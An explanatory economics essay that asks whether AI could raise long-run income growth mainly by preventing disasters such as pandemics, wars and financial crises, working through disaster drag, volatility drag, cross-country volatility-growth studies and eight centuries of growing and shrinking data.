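# Could AI Raise Long-Run Growth Mainly by Preventing Disasters?

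## The question and the terms it needs

Long-run economic growth is the average yearly rise in a country's output per person over several decades. It depends on how fast the economy grows in ordinary years and on how often and how much it shrinks. Debate about the economics of artificial intelligence (AI) has mostly been about jobs and how much more people could produce in ordinary years, as the economist Dambisa Moyo points out in *AI is about to reshape disease, war and economic growth* (2026). AI might also help countries avoid pandemics, wars, crop failures and financial crises, or get through them with smaller losses. If it did, incomes would rise faster over the decades even if nobody became more productive in ordinary years.

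### Two routes to the same income

An imaginary economy starts with income of $10,000 per person, which grows by 2 percent a year except in year 25, when output drops by a fifth. The country never makes up the lost ground, and after 50 years income is about $21,100 per person.

If the first economy adopts technology that raises growth in ordinary years from 2 to 2.5 percent but still suffers the collapse, its income after 50 years is $10,000 × 1.025⁴⁹ × 0.8, or about $26,800. If the second economy keeps growing at 2 percent in ordinary years but avoids the collapse, its income is $10,000 × 1.02⁵⁰, or about $26,900.

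| Year | No change | Faster growth, same collapse | Same growth, no collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 24 | $16,100 | $18,100 | $16,100 |
| 25 | $12,900 | $14,500 | $16,400 |
| 50 | $21,100 | $26,800 | $26,900 |

Avoiding one collapse is worth about as much as an extra half point of growth in each of the other 49 years. The date of the collapse doesn't change the economy's final size, because the yearly growth factors can be multiplied in any order, but it matters a good deal to the people who live through it. If the collapse comes in year 25, the faster-growing economy goes from 12 percent ahead in year 24 to 12 percent behind a year later, and takes the remaining 25 years to catch up.

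### Output, growth and disasters

Income in the example means gross domestic product (GDP) per person. GDP is the monetary value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Statisticians remove the effect of inflation to get real GDP, which lets them compare one year with another. As Callen explains in *Gross Domestic Product*, they leave out most unpaid work, so a baker's loaf counts if he sells it but not if he makes it for his family. GDP is called "gross" because statisticians don't deduct wear on machines and buildings. As a result, after a flood or a war, they count the rebuilding as output without subtracting the damage.

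The economic historians Broadberry and Wallis (2025), in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance*, measure long-run performance over 50 years or more and split it into two parts. The growing contribution is the share of years in which the economy grew, times its average growth rate in those years. The shrinking contribution is the same product for the years in which it shrank. Together they make up long-run growth, g:

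g = f(+) × g(+) + f(−) × g(−)

Here f is the share of years, and g(+) and g(−) are the average rates. In the faster economy, the sum is 0.98 × 2.5 + 0.02 × (−20) = 2.45 − 0.40 = 2.05 percent a year. The steady economy grows at only 2 percent but ends up slightly richer, because a simple average of yearly rates overstates how fast income compounds whenever the rates vary. Economists call this gap volatility drag (roughly σ²/2).

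The σ in that expression is volatility, the standard deviation of yearly growth rates, which measures how widely they vary around their average. It is zero in the steady economy and about 3.2 percentage points in the faster one. Volatility is a poor measure of disasters because good years raise it as well as bad ones. For example, an economy that alternates between no growth and 4 percent growth has a volatility of 2 percentage points but never shrinks.

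Disasters therefore need their own definition. Barro and Ursúa (2008), in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, count an economic disaster whenever GDP or consumer spending per person falls by at least 10 percent from peak to trough, over one or more years. Three successive falls of 4 percent qualify because they compound to 11.5 percent, but they would not have qualified in Barro's 2006 study, which set the threshold at 15 percent. The choice between GDP and consumer spending also matters, especially in wartime. British GDP rose during both world wars while consumer spending fell sharply, and military expenditure made up most of the difference. The definition doesn't count deaths, so it can include a banking crisis that kills nobody and exclude an epidemic that kills many people.

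How much a disaster costs in the long run depends on the permanent loss, which is the part of the fall that the economy never recovers, measured against the path it would otherwise have followed. Ćorić and Škrabić Perić (2024) point out in *Recovery from economic disasters* that output normally grows over time, so a return to the old level does not show that a country has regained what it lost. The faster economy, for example, regains its old peak of $18,100 about nine years after the collapse, but without the collapse its income would by then have been around $23,200.

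Nobody can observe the path an economy would have followed without a disaster. Economists have to estimate it, often by drawing a smooth trend through the actual figures. *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (Cerra and Saxena, 2018) describes how this can go wrong. Once the bad years enter the data, they pull the estimated trend down, so the gap between the trend and the actual figures closes even without a recovery. Any estimate of permanent loss therefore depends on a judgement about the unobserved path.

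The central productivity term is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, calculates TFP growth by subtracting the growth of each input, weighted by its share of costs, from output growth. Suppose output grows by 3 percent, capital by 3 percent and labour by 1.5 percent, and capital makes up a third of costs and labour the rest. Capital and labour then contribute one percentage point each, which leaves TFP growth of 1 percent. TFP growth can come from new technology, better management, or a shift of workers and machines to firms that use them well.

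TFP and disasters are harder to separate than their definitions suggest, because a disaster can lower measured TFP. A factory shut by a crisis still counts as capital, so output falls by more than measured inputs do, and TFP appears to drop. Crediting AI with every change in TFP would therefore count some of the gains from prevention as productivity. A fair comparison has to use AI's effect on TFP in years without a disaster.

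### Level, growth and welfare

A collapse can leave a country with a lower level of income, slower growth or lower welfare, and people often treat these as the same thing.

In the example, the growth rate returns to normal immediately after year 25. Cerra and Saxena describe the same pattern in real recessions, where growth returns to its old rate without the extra burst that would bring output back to its old trend. One such disaster lowers the level of income but not the later growth rate. It also lowers average growth over any period that includes it, but this effect fades as the period lengthens. With ordinary growth of 2 percent and a single fall of a fifth, average growth is 1.5 percent over 50 years, 1.75 percent over a century and 1.95 percent over five centuries.

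If a fall of that size instead happens once every 50 years, average growth stays at 1.5 percent however long the period. Income is 22 percent below the undisturbed path after the first collapse, 38 percent below after the second and 62 percent below after the fourth. (The first figure is a little more than a fifth because the country also misses a year of normal growth.) The disaster drag is the growth that a country loses to disasters on average, calculated as the yearly probability of a disaster times its permanent loss. Here it is 2 percent times 22 percent, or about 0.4 percentage points a year. Compounding brings the actual loss closer to 0.5 points, because an economy that has fallen 22 percent must grow 28 percent to recover.

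All of this assumes that the losses last. If countries eventually made up each loss, disasters would still reduce their income for years, but wouldn't affect growth over the very long run. Cerra and Saxena argue in *Growth dynamics* that economies do not, on average, regain lost output, and that wars and crises therefore lower long-run growth. A loss that took forty years to make up would not be permanent, but it would last most of a working life.

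The same distinction applies to AI's possible effects. Preventing one pandemic would raise the level of income, while permanently halving the yearly probability of pandemics would raise the growth rate. Likewise, a 5 percent rise in TFP spread over ten years adds about half a point to annual growth for that decade and nothing afterwards, whereas a lasting increase in the pace of invention would add to growth every year. Comparing a permanent gain from one source with a temporary gain from the other would be a mistake, and the only way to guard against it is to measure both over the same span of years.

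Welfare means how well off people are, and it can diverge from income. The IMF's *The search continues for a better gauge of prosperity than GDP alone* (2021) gives the example of the United States during Covid-19. Real GDP per person rose slightly, from $58,333 at the end of 2019 to $58,454 in the second quarter of 2021, but that measure doesn't account for the people who died. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, provides figures for a rough comparison in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* He says the country in effect spent about 4 percent of GDP, through reduced activity, to address a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent. That is about $2,300 per person. US policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, so removing a 0.3 percent risk of death is worth about $30,000 per person. Preventing disasters could therefore be worth a great deal to people and still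 add little to measured growth.

### The claim in two forms

The strong form of the claim is that, over several decades, AI would add more to income per person by making disasters rarer or less severe than by raising productivity. The weak form is that preventing disasters with AI would add noticeably to growth and gets less money and attention than the size of that effect would justify.

Few people have defended the strong form outright. Moyo comes close because she treats disease, war and economic upheaval as central to AI's consequences, but she expects harm as well as good and does not rank prevention above productivity. The weak form has clearer support. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, calls work on risk-reducing applications under-explored relative to its importance. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*,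 Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies much higher government spending against catastrophes. These arguments are mainly about survival and lives, so they don't automatically apply to GDP.

The question covers several uses of AI. Forecasting systems might warn of an outbreak or a failed harvest early enough for someone to act. Drug and vaccine design could shorten the emergency after an outbreak starts, though it would not prevent the outbreak. Software that finds flaws in other software lets engineers fix them before attackers exploit them, but it is equally useful to attackers. *Who Pays?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, therefore urges AI companies to consider how they can safely open their cybersecurity models to a wide range of customers. Decision-support tools help officials understand a fast-moving crisis or find terms that both sides of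 a dispute could accept. Autonomous agents can act on their own, so they could respond to a failing power grid faster than any human operator, but they could also cause a grid to fail.

The first requirement of the strong form is that disasters slow growth enough. Prevention cannot restore more growth than disasters take away, so the disaster drag is a ceiling on the gain. In the imaginary economy, that ceiling is half a percentage point a year, and AI would reach it only by preventing every collapse. Evidence that real losses are large and lasting would raise the estimated ceiling, and evidence that countries usually catch up after disasters would lower it.

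The size of the rival effect is much less certain. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives forecasts ranging from a few percent of extra GDP over a decade to explosive growth. A gain of 3 percent over ten years is about 0.3 percentage points a year, which preventing two out of three collapses would match. Even preventing every collapse would add less than explosive growth would.

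AI also has to be the reason that losses fall. An accurate forecast is weak evidence of this by itself, because governments can ignore it, and some disasters happen even though everyone expected them. Better evidence would be a case in which officials acted on a warning they would not have had without AI, and losses fell as a result.

Any new dangers AI creates count against the disasters it prevents. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for the research organisation RAND, argues that AI's value depends on how much of its benefit remains after losses from accidents, misuse and wider disruption. The Australian politician Andrew Leigh, in remarks published by the Australian Treasury (2026), raises the possibility that modern economies are systematically better at producing dangerous capabilities than at building safeguards. If that is true of AI, it could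 make disasters worse on balance, in which case both forms of the claim would fail.

The weak form can be true even if the effect is smaller, but it needs separate evidence that such tools are neglected. Finding that evidence means comparing what governments and firms already spend on the tools with what the tools could save. If companies can profit from selling them, the market may supply most of the tools worth having. Forethought expects this to happen eventually, with gaps and delays.

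Waiting to see whether disasters become rarer would reveal very little about whether AI prevents them. A country with a 2 percent yearly chance of disaster has a 67 percent chance of getting through twenty years without one. If AI halved the yearly risk, that chance would be 82 percent, so twenty years without a disaster would be likely in either case. More useful evidence comes from smaller events that happen often enough to count, such as outbreaks that health officials contain and software flaws that engineers fix before anyone exploits them.

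## How unstable growth compounds to less, and whether it also slows investment

An economy that grows by 6 percent one year and shrinks by 2 percent the next has an average growth rate of 2 percent, but it ends up poorer than one that grows by 2 percent every year. Over two years its income rises by a factor of 1.06 × 0.98 = 1.0388, compared with 1.02 × 1.02 = 1.0404 in the steady economy. Its compound growth rate, the constant rate that would produce the same income, is 1.92 percent. If both economies start at $10,000 per person, the uneven one reaches about $25,900 after 50 years and the steady one about $26,900.

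### Where the drag comes from

The missing 0.08 percentage points are the volatility drag. Logarithms make it easier to see, because they turn the multiplication of yearly growth factors into addition. Compound growth therefore depends on the average of ln(1 + r), where r is growth in a single year. For small values of r,

ln(1 + r) ≈ r − r²/2

The average of r is the simple average growth rate, μ, and the average of r² is μ² + σ². Average log growth is therefore about μ − μ²/2 − σ²/2. An economy with a constant growth rate G has log growth of about G − G²/2. Setting the two equal, and treating G²/2 and μ²/2 as the same because G is close to μ, leaves

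G ≈ μ − σ²/2

In the example, growth each year is 4 percentage points away from the average, so σ is 0.04 and the drag is 0.04²/2 = 0.0008, or 0.08 percentage points.

Because the drag depends on the square of volatility, ordinary fluctuations reduce growth very little. Volatility of 2 percent implies a drag of 0.02 points a year, and volatility of 5 percent implies 0.125 points. *Cross-Country Evidence on the Link Between Volatility and Growth* (Ramey and Ramey, 1995) lists the volatility of 92 countries between the early 1960s and 1985. Sweden had the lowest, at 1.81 percent, and the United States had 2.59 percent, which implies a drag of about 0.03 points. Only seven countries were above 10 percent, the level at which the drag reaches half a point. Iraq had the highest, at 17.47 percent, which implies a drag of about 1.5 points.

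### Why large falls need a separate term

Volatility drag accounts for only a small part of the growth lost to collapses. An economy whose output falls by a fifth once every 50 years, as in the earlier example, loses about half a percentage point of growth a year. The lower simple average accounts for 0.44 points of that loss and the drag for only about 0.05, so measuring the loss with σ²/2 would miss about nine-tenths of it.

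The approximation also gets worse as falls get larger, because it leaves out later terms in the logarithm's expansion. A permanent loss of a share b of income lowers log income by −ln(1 − b), which equals b + b²/2 + b³/3 + .... The later terms are negligible for a loss of 5 percent but large for a loss of 80 percent. The table shows how much a loss of each size reduces annual growth, in percentage points, if it happens once a century on average.

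| Permanent loss | Probability × loss | Adding half the variance | Probability × log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 1.12 | 1.61 |

It is better to keep disasters out of σ altogether and give them their own term:

long-run log growth = m − p × [−ln(1 − b)]

Here m is average log growth without disasters, p is the yearly probability of a disaster and b is its permanent loss. The second term is the exact disaster drag. With a 2 percent yearly probability and a 22 percent loss, the drag is 0.50 points a year, while multiplying probability by loss gives 0.44 points.

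A separate term also helps because measured volatility can miss rare disasters. A country with a 1 percent yearly chance of losing half its income has a 78 percent chance of avoiding such a loss for 25 years. If it does, its measured volatility over those years could be as low as Sweden's, even though the risk lowers its long-run growth by 0.69 percentage points a year.

### What steadier growth would add

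Under the formula, whether a reduction in volatility raises growth depends on what happens to the good years.

In logarithms, the economy that alternates between 6 percent growth and a 2 percent fall has growth of 5.83 and −2.02 percent, which averages 1.90. If a government halves each year's distance from that average, log growth alternates between 3.86 and −0.06 percent, but the average is still 1.90 and income still rises by a factor of 1.0388 every two years. The drag falls from 0.08 to 0.02 points, but the simple average falls by the same amount, from 2.00 to 1.94 percent.

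A symmetric narrowing of log growth therefore does not change long-run growth. Stabilization raises it only if falls become rarer or smaller without an equal reduction in the rises. If the government could replace the 2 percent fall with a year of no growth and keep the 6 percent years, compound growth would rise from 1.92 to 2.96 percent. Almost all of that gain would come from the higher arithmetic average.

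The idea of volatility drag comes from finance, where an investor who loses half of a portfolio has to double what is left to recover. The comparison with a national economy fails because a country's average growth rate may change when its swings get smaller. An investor can often reduce volatility while expecting the same average return, for example by spreading money across more shares.

The second difference is that a recession can leave workers and machines idle without destroying them, so output can grow unusually fast afterwards. Imagine an economy on a 2 percent growth path that shrinks by 4 percent and then grows by 8.4 percent, which returns it to the path. Its simple average growth rate is 2.19 percent and its drag is 0.19 points, but it has lost no lasting growth because the drag only offsets the rebound's extra growth. A portfolio doesn't tend to return to its old path, so the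 comparison with one works better for recessions that leave permanent losses, which Cerra and Saxena found to be the usual outcome.

### How instability could change the trend

This arithmetic takes growth in ordinary years as given. If instability also made people invest less, or invest in worse projects, it could reduce growth by far more than the drag does. Economists have proposed several ways this might happen, and several ways instability might raise growth instead.

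One of the best-known arguments that uncertainty slows investment concerns investments a firm cannot undo. Suppose a plant costs $100 million and has no resale value. Next year the firm will learn whether the plant is worth $115 million or $105 million, with equal odds. Building now brings an expected profit of $10 million, and the firm gains nothing by waiting because it would build in either case. If the two possible values are instead $150 million and $70 million, the average is still $110 million, but a firm that waits can avoid building the bad plant. This raises its expected profit to $25 million, before subtracting the cost of delay. Greater uncertainty therefore makes waiting more attractive, and investment falls while firms wait.

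Credit can produce a similar effect on innovation. In *Volatile Rates, Fragile Growth*, Gornemann, Rojas and Saffie (2026) model an economy in which households own firms and borrow from abroad against the value of those firms. A large rise in interest rates can push borrowers to their credit limit and force them to cut spending, which lowers the value of firms and tightens the limit further. An equally large cut in rates does much less good, because borrowers below their limit gain little from having it raised. More volatile interest rates therefore reduce the expected value of firms even if the average rate stays the same. With less to gain from a successful product, existing firms innovate less and fewer new firms start up.

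A slump can also do lasting damage to skills, since people out of work get less practice. However, households that fear bad years may save more, and their savings can fund more investment. Recessions may also drive out firms that use outdated methods, leaving their workers and capital for better ones. Mallick (2015), in *Elusive Relationship between Business-cycle Volatility and Long-run Growth*, describes how recessions could also lead firms to improve their productivity. Taking staff off production to reorganise a factory, for example, may cost less when orders are low.

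Theory alone can't settle which effects are stronger. *The Impact of Volatility on Long Run Growth* shows that volatility can either raise or lower growth in the same kind of model, depending largely on how strongly people dislike variation in their consumption. When uncertainty is set to the average level in a large sample of countries, growth in that model is higher than under perfect certainty.

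### Safety and productive risk

*Risk-Taking, Global Diversification, and Growth* (Obstfeld, 1994) models two kinds of capital, one safe with a low return and the other risky with a higher return. In the model, countries that share their risks with each other hold more of the risky kind, so they grow faster.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, safe capital returns 2 percent a year, and risky capital returns 5 percent on average with a standard deviation of 15 percent. In standard portfolio theory, the share of wealth that investors put into risky capital equals its extra return divided by the product of its variance and their risk aversion. With risk aversion of 4, that share is 0.03/(4 × 0.0225), or one-third, and the average return on all capital is 3 percent. If two such countries have unrelated risks and pool them equally, the variance halves, so investors put two-thirds of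 their wealth into risky capital and the average return rises to 4 percent.

Volatility also rises, from 5 to about 7 percent, because better-protected investors take on more productive risk. The added volatility lowers compound growth by only about 0.125 points, while the return rises by a full point. In this model, growth and volatility both rise when people become better protected, so a country's volatility is a poor guide to how exposed its people are.

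Acemoglu and Zilibotti (1997), in *Was Prometheus Unbound by Chance?*, apply a related idea to poor countries. Many productive projects have a minimum size, and a poor economy can afford only a few of them. Its savers can't spread their risks, so they avoid the most productive projects, and a failure among the few they do finance hits the whole economy. In their model, growth is typically erratic for a long period, then takes off and becomes steady. Countries that are lucky in their early projects take off sooner.

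In both models, people invest more productively when they can share risk. Making disasters rarer could have a similar effect. For example, farmers might plant a higher-yielding crop if they no longer feared losing everything in a drought. But neither model is direct evidence of this, and protection can also encourage people to take risks that undo it.

The size of the benefit in Obstfeld's model also depends on how growth is measured. Boucekkine, Pintus and Zou (2017) distinguish the growth of average wealth from average growth, and find that switching from one measure to the other can reverse the model's conclusion about whether financial integration raises growth. Average growth is the measure that matches compounding, whereas the growth of average wealth can be high because of a few very fortunate outcomes even when most possible outcomes are poor.

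### What happens when economists compare countries

The modern evidence starts with Ramey and Ramey, who compared volatility and average growth in 92 countries from 1962 to 1985 and in 24 OECD members, mostly rich countries, from 1952 to 1988. In the larger group, each extra point of volatility was associated with 0.154 points less growth a year, but differences in volatility accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in growth. In the OECD group, the relationship was slightly positive and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

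Adjusting for investment, population growth, education and initial income changed the coefficient on volatility to −0.211 in the larger group of countries and −0.385 in the OECD group. The OECD estimate narrowly missed the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. Taken at face value, the estimate for the larger group means that a country with volatility of 5 percent grows 0.63 percentage points a year more slowly than a similar country with volatility of 2 percent. Volatility drag explains only about 0.1 points of that gap, so most of it would have to come from slower trend growth.

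Lower investment doesn't seem to explain why volatile countries grow more slowly. When Ramey and Ramey measured volatility by the unpredictable part of growth, its coefficient across 92 countries was −0.178 after adjusting for initial investment and −0.175 without adjusting for investment. If volatile countries grew slowly because they invested less, the adjustment should have brought the coefficient much closer to zero. Ramey and Ramey also found no reliable link between volatility and the share of GDP that countries invested, after accounting for other differences. These results count against the argument about firms waiting to invest, but less against Obstfeld's model or Acemoglu and Zilibotti's, because a shift from productive projects to safe ones can leave total investment unchanged.

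Chatterjee and Shukayev (2006), in *Are Average Growth Rate and Volatility Related?*, found that Ramey and Ramey's basic result depends on how growth is measured. Ramey and Ramey had used differences in logarithms. When Chatterjee and Shukayev used ordinary percentage changes with the same data, the coefficient shrank from −0.154 to −0.060 and was no longer statistically significant. When they adjusted for other differences between countries, it shrank from −0.211 to −0.080 and was also insignificant.

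Part of this is volatility drag. When Chatterjee and Shukayev switched from simple to compound average growth, changing nothing else and still measuring volatility in ordinary percentages, the coefficient went from −0.060 to −0.132. Arithmetic therefore explains more than half of the relationship between volatility and compound growth in these data, without any theory about investment.

A cruder comparison supports the same conclusion. Chatterjee and Shukayev compared the fastest-growing 40 percent of 109 countries with the slowest-growing 40 percent between 1960 and 1996. Average growth was 3.78 percent in the fast group and 0.27 percent in the slow group, but volatility was nearly the same, at 5.27 and 5.95 percent.

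Mallick makes a different objection, that very different histories can have the same measured volatility. One country might alternate between growing by 2 percent and shrinking by 2 percent for 20 years. Another might grow by 2 percent a year for ten years and then shrink by 2 percent a year for ten more. Both would have the same average growth and volatility, although only the second would have had a lost decade.

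To separate the two, he split each country's growth into swings that last less than eight years, which he calls business-cycle volatility, and slower movements in the trend. For 103 countries between 1980 and 2007, the coefficient on business-cycle volatility was −0.157 when he left out trend volatility, but a statistically insignificant 0.053 when he included it. Trend volatility had a coefficient of −0.458, so a typical difference in it between countries was associated with 0.48 percentage points less growth a year. In Ramey and Ramey's sample of 92 countries, the business-cycle coefficient also shrank, from −0.109 to almost exactly zero. Their OECD result held after the split, but it disappeared when he used revised GDP data.

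Mallick kept this conclusion in the journal version, *The growth-volatility relationship redux* (2018). The conclusion fits the arithmetic of permanent losses quite well, since long setbacks do much more harm than short fluctuations that reverse. But a country that shrinks for a decade will tend to have both lower average growth and a more volatile trend, so the coefficient on trend volatility may partly describe long slumps without identifying what caused them.

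Other studies have found that volatile countries grow faster. Chatterjee and Shukayev cite Kormendi and Meguire, who found this in 47 countries in 1985, and Grier and Tullock, who confirmed it in 113 countries in 1989. Ramey and Ramey suggest that one reason studies disagree is that they pick up different kinds of volatility. In their OECD group, growth was lower where output moved unpredictably but somewhat higher where it moved predictably.

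Newer methods haven't produced agreement. Ekinci (2022), in *Relationship Between Output Volatility and Output in OECD Countries Revisited*, reviews a study by Deniz and colleagues that found a positive effect in seven of nine groups of countries, and one by Charles and Darné that found no relationship in US industrial production between 1919 and 2017. A third, by Trypsteen, covered 13 OECD countries and found that growth was higher when volatility came from within a country and lower when it came from abroad. Ekinci's own results, from 60 years of monthly industrial production data for 12 countries, vary by country.

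Some of the conflict may arise because sudden growth spurts and sharp recessions both raise σ. Bekaert and Popov studied 110 countries between 1960 and 2009 and linked high volatility to growth spurts in emerging economies, but to sharp recessions after financial crises in rich ones. A single coefficient for all countries averages over both kinds of volatility.

### What can be called causal

Even if volatile countries consistently grew more slowly, that would not show that volatility slows growth, because bad government could cause both. Dawson (2025), in *The Empirical Volatility-Growth Relationship*, found that the link across 99 countries shrank or vanished after he accounted for economic freedom. Volatility went with lower growth only in countries with very little economic freedom.

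Growth can also make an economy more stable. Koren and Tenreyro (2016) argue in *Technological Diversification* that as countries develop, their firms use a wider variety of inputs, so trouble with any one of them does less damage. Antonakakis and Badinger (2012) found that in the G7 economies, unexpected volatility lowered growth and unexpected growth lowered volatility.

Ramey and Ramey tried to account for fixed differences between countries by using swings in government spending, which made output more or less volatile at different times in the same country. The negative relationship remained in the OECD group, though it was only marginally significant. This rules out explanations that don't change over time, such as geography, but not a political crisis that disrupts both spending and growth. They acknowledge that the relationship can be read as causal only if the swings in spending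 had an independent origin.

Gornemann and colleagues have a stronger design because they start with events outside the countries they study. They measure uncertainty over US monetary policy by how often newspapers write about it, then remove the part that US economic and financial conditions can explain. Slow growth in Chile or South Africa is unlikely to have caused the changes that remain. They followed seven emerging economies and six advanced ones from 1993 to 2019, and used GDP, consumption and investment together to separate lasting changes in the trend from temporary ones.

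A one-standard-deviation rise in uncertainty lowered the trend level of output in the emerging economies by 0.25 to 0.65 percent after three years, depending on the method. There was no sign of a later burst of growth to make up the loss. The effect in the advanced economies was small and usually statistically weak. Losses were also larger in the emerging economies under three other measures of uncertainty.

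This is reasonable evidence that financial uncertainty can cause lasting losses where credit is tight. Their explanation, that tight credit holds back innovation, is less certain because it comes from their model. The model was fitted to Mexico and reproduces the difference between the two groups, but volatility alone accounts for only about 30 percent of the response in it. The rest comes from the higher interest rates that lenders charge in uncertain times.

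The estimate also concerns the level of output rather than its growth rate. Each surprise rise in uncertainty causes a single loss of 0.25 percent, which is small next to a collapse of a fifth. The statistical model is linear, so a surprise fall in uncertainty raises the trend by as much as an equal rise lowers it, and over many years the surprises roughly cancel out. Economists would need evidence from a lasting change in uncertainty to know how much faster Mexico would grow in a permanently calmer world. Calm could also make financial crises more likely. When Gornemann and colleagues held interest-rate volatility constant in the Mexican version of their model, households borrowed more, and the yearly probability of a crisis rose from 2.7 to 3.2 percent.

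None of these studies isolates how investment would change if pandemics, wars or crop failures became rarer. An estimate of what AI could add by preventing disasters should therefore begin with the output that countries would no longer lose. Trend growth could plausibly also rise in countries where credit is scarce, but the evidence is too weak to estimate by how much.

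## Eight centuries of growing and shrinking economies

The longest record of output lost in bad years comes from Broadberry and Wallis, whose figures for some countries go back to the thirteenth century. They argue that countries became rich mainly because their economies shrank less often and less severely, and that faster growth in good years contributed much less.

They use the identity given earlier, which adds the contributions of growing and shrinking years. Their growing rate is average growth in years when income rose, and their shrinking rate is the average in years when it fell. Between 1950 and 2008, for example, 18 rich countries grew in 88 percent of years, by an average of 3.06 percent, and shrank in the other 12 percent, by an average of 1.23 percent. Long-run growth was therefore 0.88 × 3.06 − 0.12 × 1.23, or about 2.55 percent a year.

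Turning a bad year into a good one both reduces shrinking and increases growth. If income rises by 3 percent in a year when it would otherwise have fallen by 3 percent, half of the gain counts as less shrinking and half as more growth.

### Three sets of data

The 18 countries are 14 in Western Europe plus the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Their annual figures come from a database that the economic historian Angus Maddison left at his death in 2010. All rates in the table are in percent a year. (The contributions differ slightly from frequency times rate, probably because of how the countries are averaged.)

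| Period | Share of years shrinking | Growing rate | Shrinking rate | Growing contribution | Shrinking contribution | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–70 | 34% | 3.88 | −3.04 | 2.47 | −1.08 | 1.40 |
| 1870–1910 | 33% | 3.16 | −2.30 | 2.10 | −0.79 | 1.31 |
| 1910–50 | 35% | 5.20 | −6.10 | 3.33 | −2.09 | 1.23 |
| 1950–2008 | 12% | 3.06 | −1.23 | 2.72 | −0.16 | 2.55 |

Between the first period and the last, growth rose by 1.15 percentage points. Broadberry and Wallis attribute 79 percent of that rise to less shrinking and 21 percent to more growing. The 21 percent came from good years becoming more common, since the average good year was weaker after 1950 than before 1870.

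The 79 percent depends a good deal on the starting point and the choice of countries. If the comparison starts in 1870–1910, less shrinking accounts for about half of the rise. Country figures in the 2017 working paper by Broadberry and Wallis imply a share of 58 percent for the 14 European countries, 55 percent for the United Kingdom, 48 percent for Italy, 30 percent for Spain and 18 percent for the Netherlands, where the growing rate rose from 1.70 to 2.92 percent. The full sample gives a higher number partly because the few New World figures from before 1870, which don't include the United States, vary widely, with growth of 8.74 percent in good years and falls of 6.13 percent in bad ones. Less shrinking helped in all these cases, but it was not generally four times as important as more growing.

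The second dataset, the Penn World Table, covers 142 countries between 1950 and 2011. The richest group, with incomes above $20,000 per person in 2000, grew by 2.83 percent a year, and the poorest, with incomes below $2,000, by 0.85 percent. When the poorest countries grew, they grew about as fast as the richest. But they shrank in 37 percent of years, compared with 16 percent for the richest, and their declines were nearly twice as large. Broadberry and Wallis find that shrinking explains 64 percent of the gap in growth between the two groups.

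This comparison calls for caution for two reasons. First, Broadberry and Wallis sorted countries by their income near the end of the period, so a country whose economy had kept collapsing was more likely to land in the poorest group. Second, the middle groups show that countries can shrink a lot and still do well. Countries with incomes between $5,000 and $10,000 lost about three times as much growth to bad years as the richest did, but grew just as fast overall because their growth in good years averaged more than 5 percent.

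The third dataset covers Britain, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain, in some cases from 1270. Before the nineteenth century, these economies shrank in about half of all years. Between 1348 and 1870, Britain had 35 runs of at least three years of growth and Italy had 40, yet Britain overtook Italy. The difference was that Britain had fewer runs of shrinking, 19 to Italy's 29.

Broadberry and Wallis look most closely at Britain in the eighteenth century, when the Industrial Revolution began. Growth per person rose from 0.15 percent a year in 1700–50 to 0.43 percent in 1750–1800. Less shrinking explains more than the whole increase, because the loss from shrinking years fell from 1.33 to 0.91 percentage points, while the contribution from growing years also fell, from 1.48 to 1.34.

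This is the weakest of the three cases, because the improvement is only 0.28 points and the data are uncertain. In the 2017 version, shrinking reduced Britain's growth by 2.15 points a year in 1700–50, and later revisions lowered that figure by more than a third. Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fit a single trend of 0.27 percent a year to 1707–1822, a period that includes the acceleration Broadberry and Wallis explain.

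### How much growth the bad years cost

These figures give a rough limit on what prevention could add to growth. If income had stood still in every year when it fell, growth would have been 0.37 percentage points a year higher in the richest group of countries and 1.63 points higher in the poorest. Over 50 years, that would make the richest countries about 20 percent richer than they would otherwise be, and the poorest more than twice as rich.

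Replacing every bad year with an average good one would raise long-run growth much more. Growth would then equal the average rate in good years, which is about 1 percentage point higher for the richest group and 3.1 points higher for the poorest.

But growth in good years includes rebounds from bad ones, so it overstates how fast a country would grow if its economy never shrank. Between 1910 and 1950, two world wars and the Depression pushed the shrinking rate to −6.10 percent, and the recoveries helped push the growing rate to 5.20 percent. If every year had been like the average good year, income per person would have multiplied more than sevenfold in four decades. It actually rose by about 60 percent, and it is implausible that peace and sound banking alone would have made up the difference.

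The same problem affects an estimate in Andersson's *Resilience to Economic Shrinking* (2018), which compares 47 developing countries from 1951 to 2016. African economies shrank in 34 percent of years, Latin American ones in 25 percent and Asian ones in 15 percent. Andersson calculated that if Africa had kept its own growth in good years but had shrunk only as often and as deeply as Asia, its income per person in 2016 would have been $9,245 instead of $3,011. That is about 1.7 percentage points of extra growth a year for 66 years. Much of it comes from replacing African slumps with African booms, but some of those booms were recoveries from the slumps that the calculation removes.

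How much this matters depends on whether economies regain what they lose. Crafts and Mills tested this for Britain between 1270 and 1913. They divided the data into periods and found that, within each one, income per person returned fairly quickly to its trend after a shock. If so, a bad year in that era did little lasting damage, and preventing it would have added little to long-run growth. Trend growth also rose after 1822, from 0.27 to 1.03 percent a year. Milder slumps can't easily explain that rise if the effects of slumps were temporary. Crafts and Mills chose the dates separating the periods by eye, guided by historians' accounts, so the exact growth rates are less certain than the general pattern.

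By contrast, Cerra and Saxena found that modern recessions leave lasting losses. Both findings could be true, because a failed harvest in 1700 could be followed by a normal one in 1701, whereas a banking crisis can leave firms short of credit for years.

The smaller numbers, 0.37 and 1.63 points, are therefore the more sensible ceilings for AI, although they aren't strict limits. A country that avoided a fall would usually have grown a little instead of standing still, which would raise the gain, but it would also lose the rebound, which would reduce it. Many shrinking years are mild recessions rather than disasters, and errors in poor countries' statistics can create a false fall in one year and a false recovery in the next.

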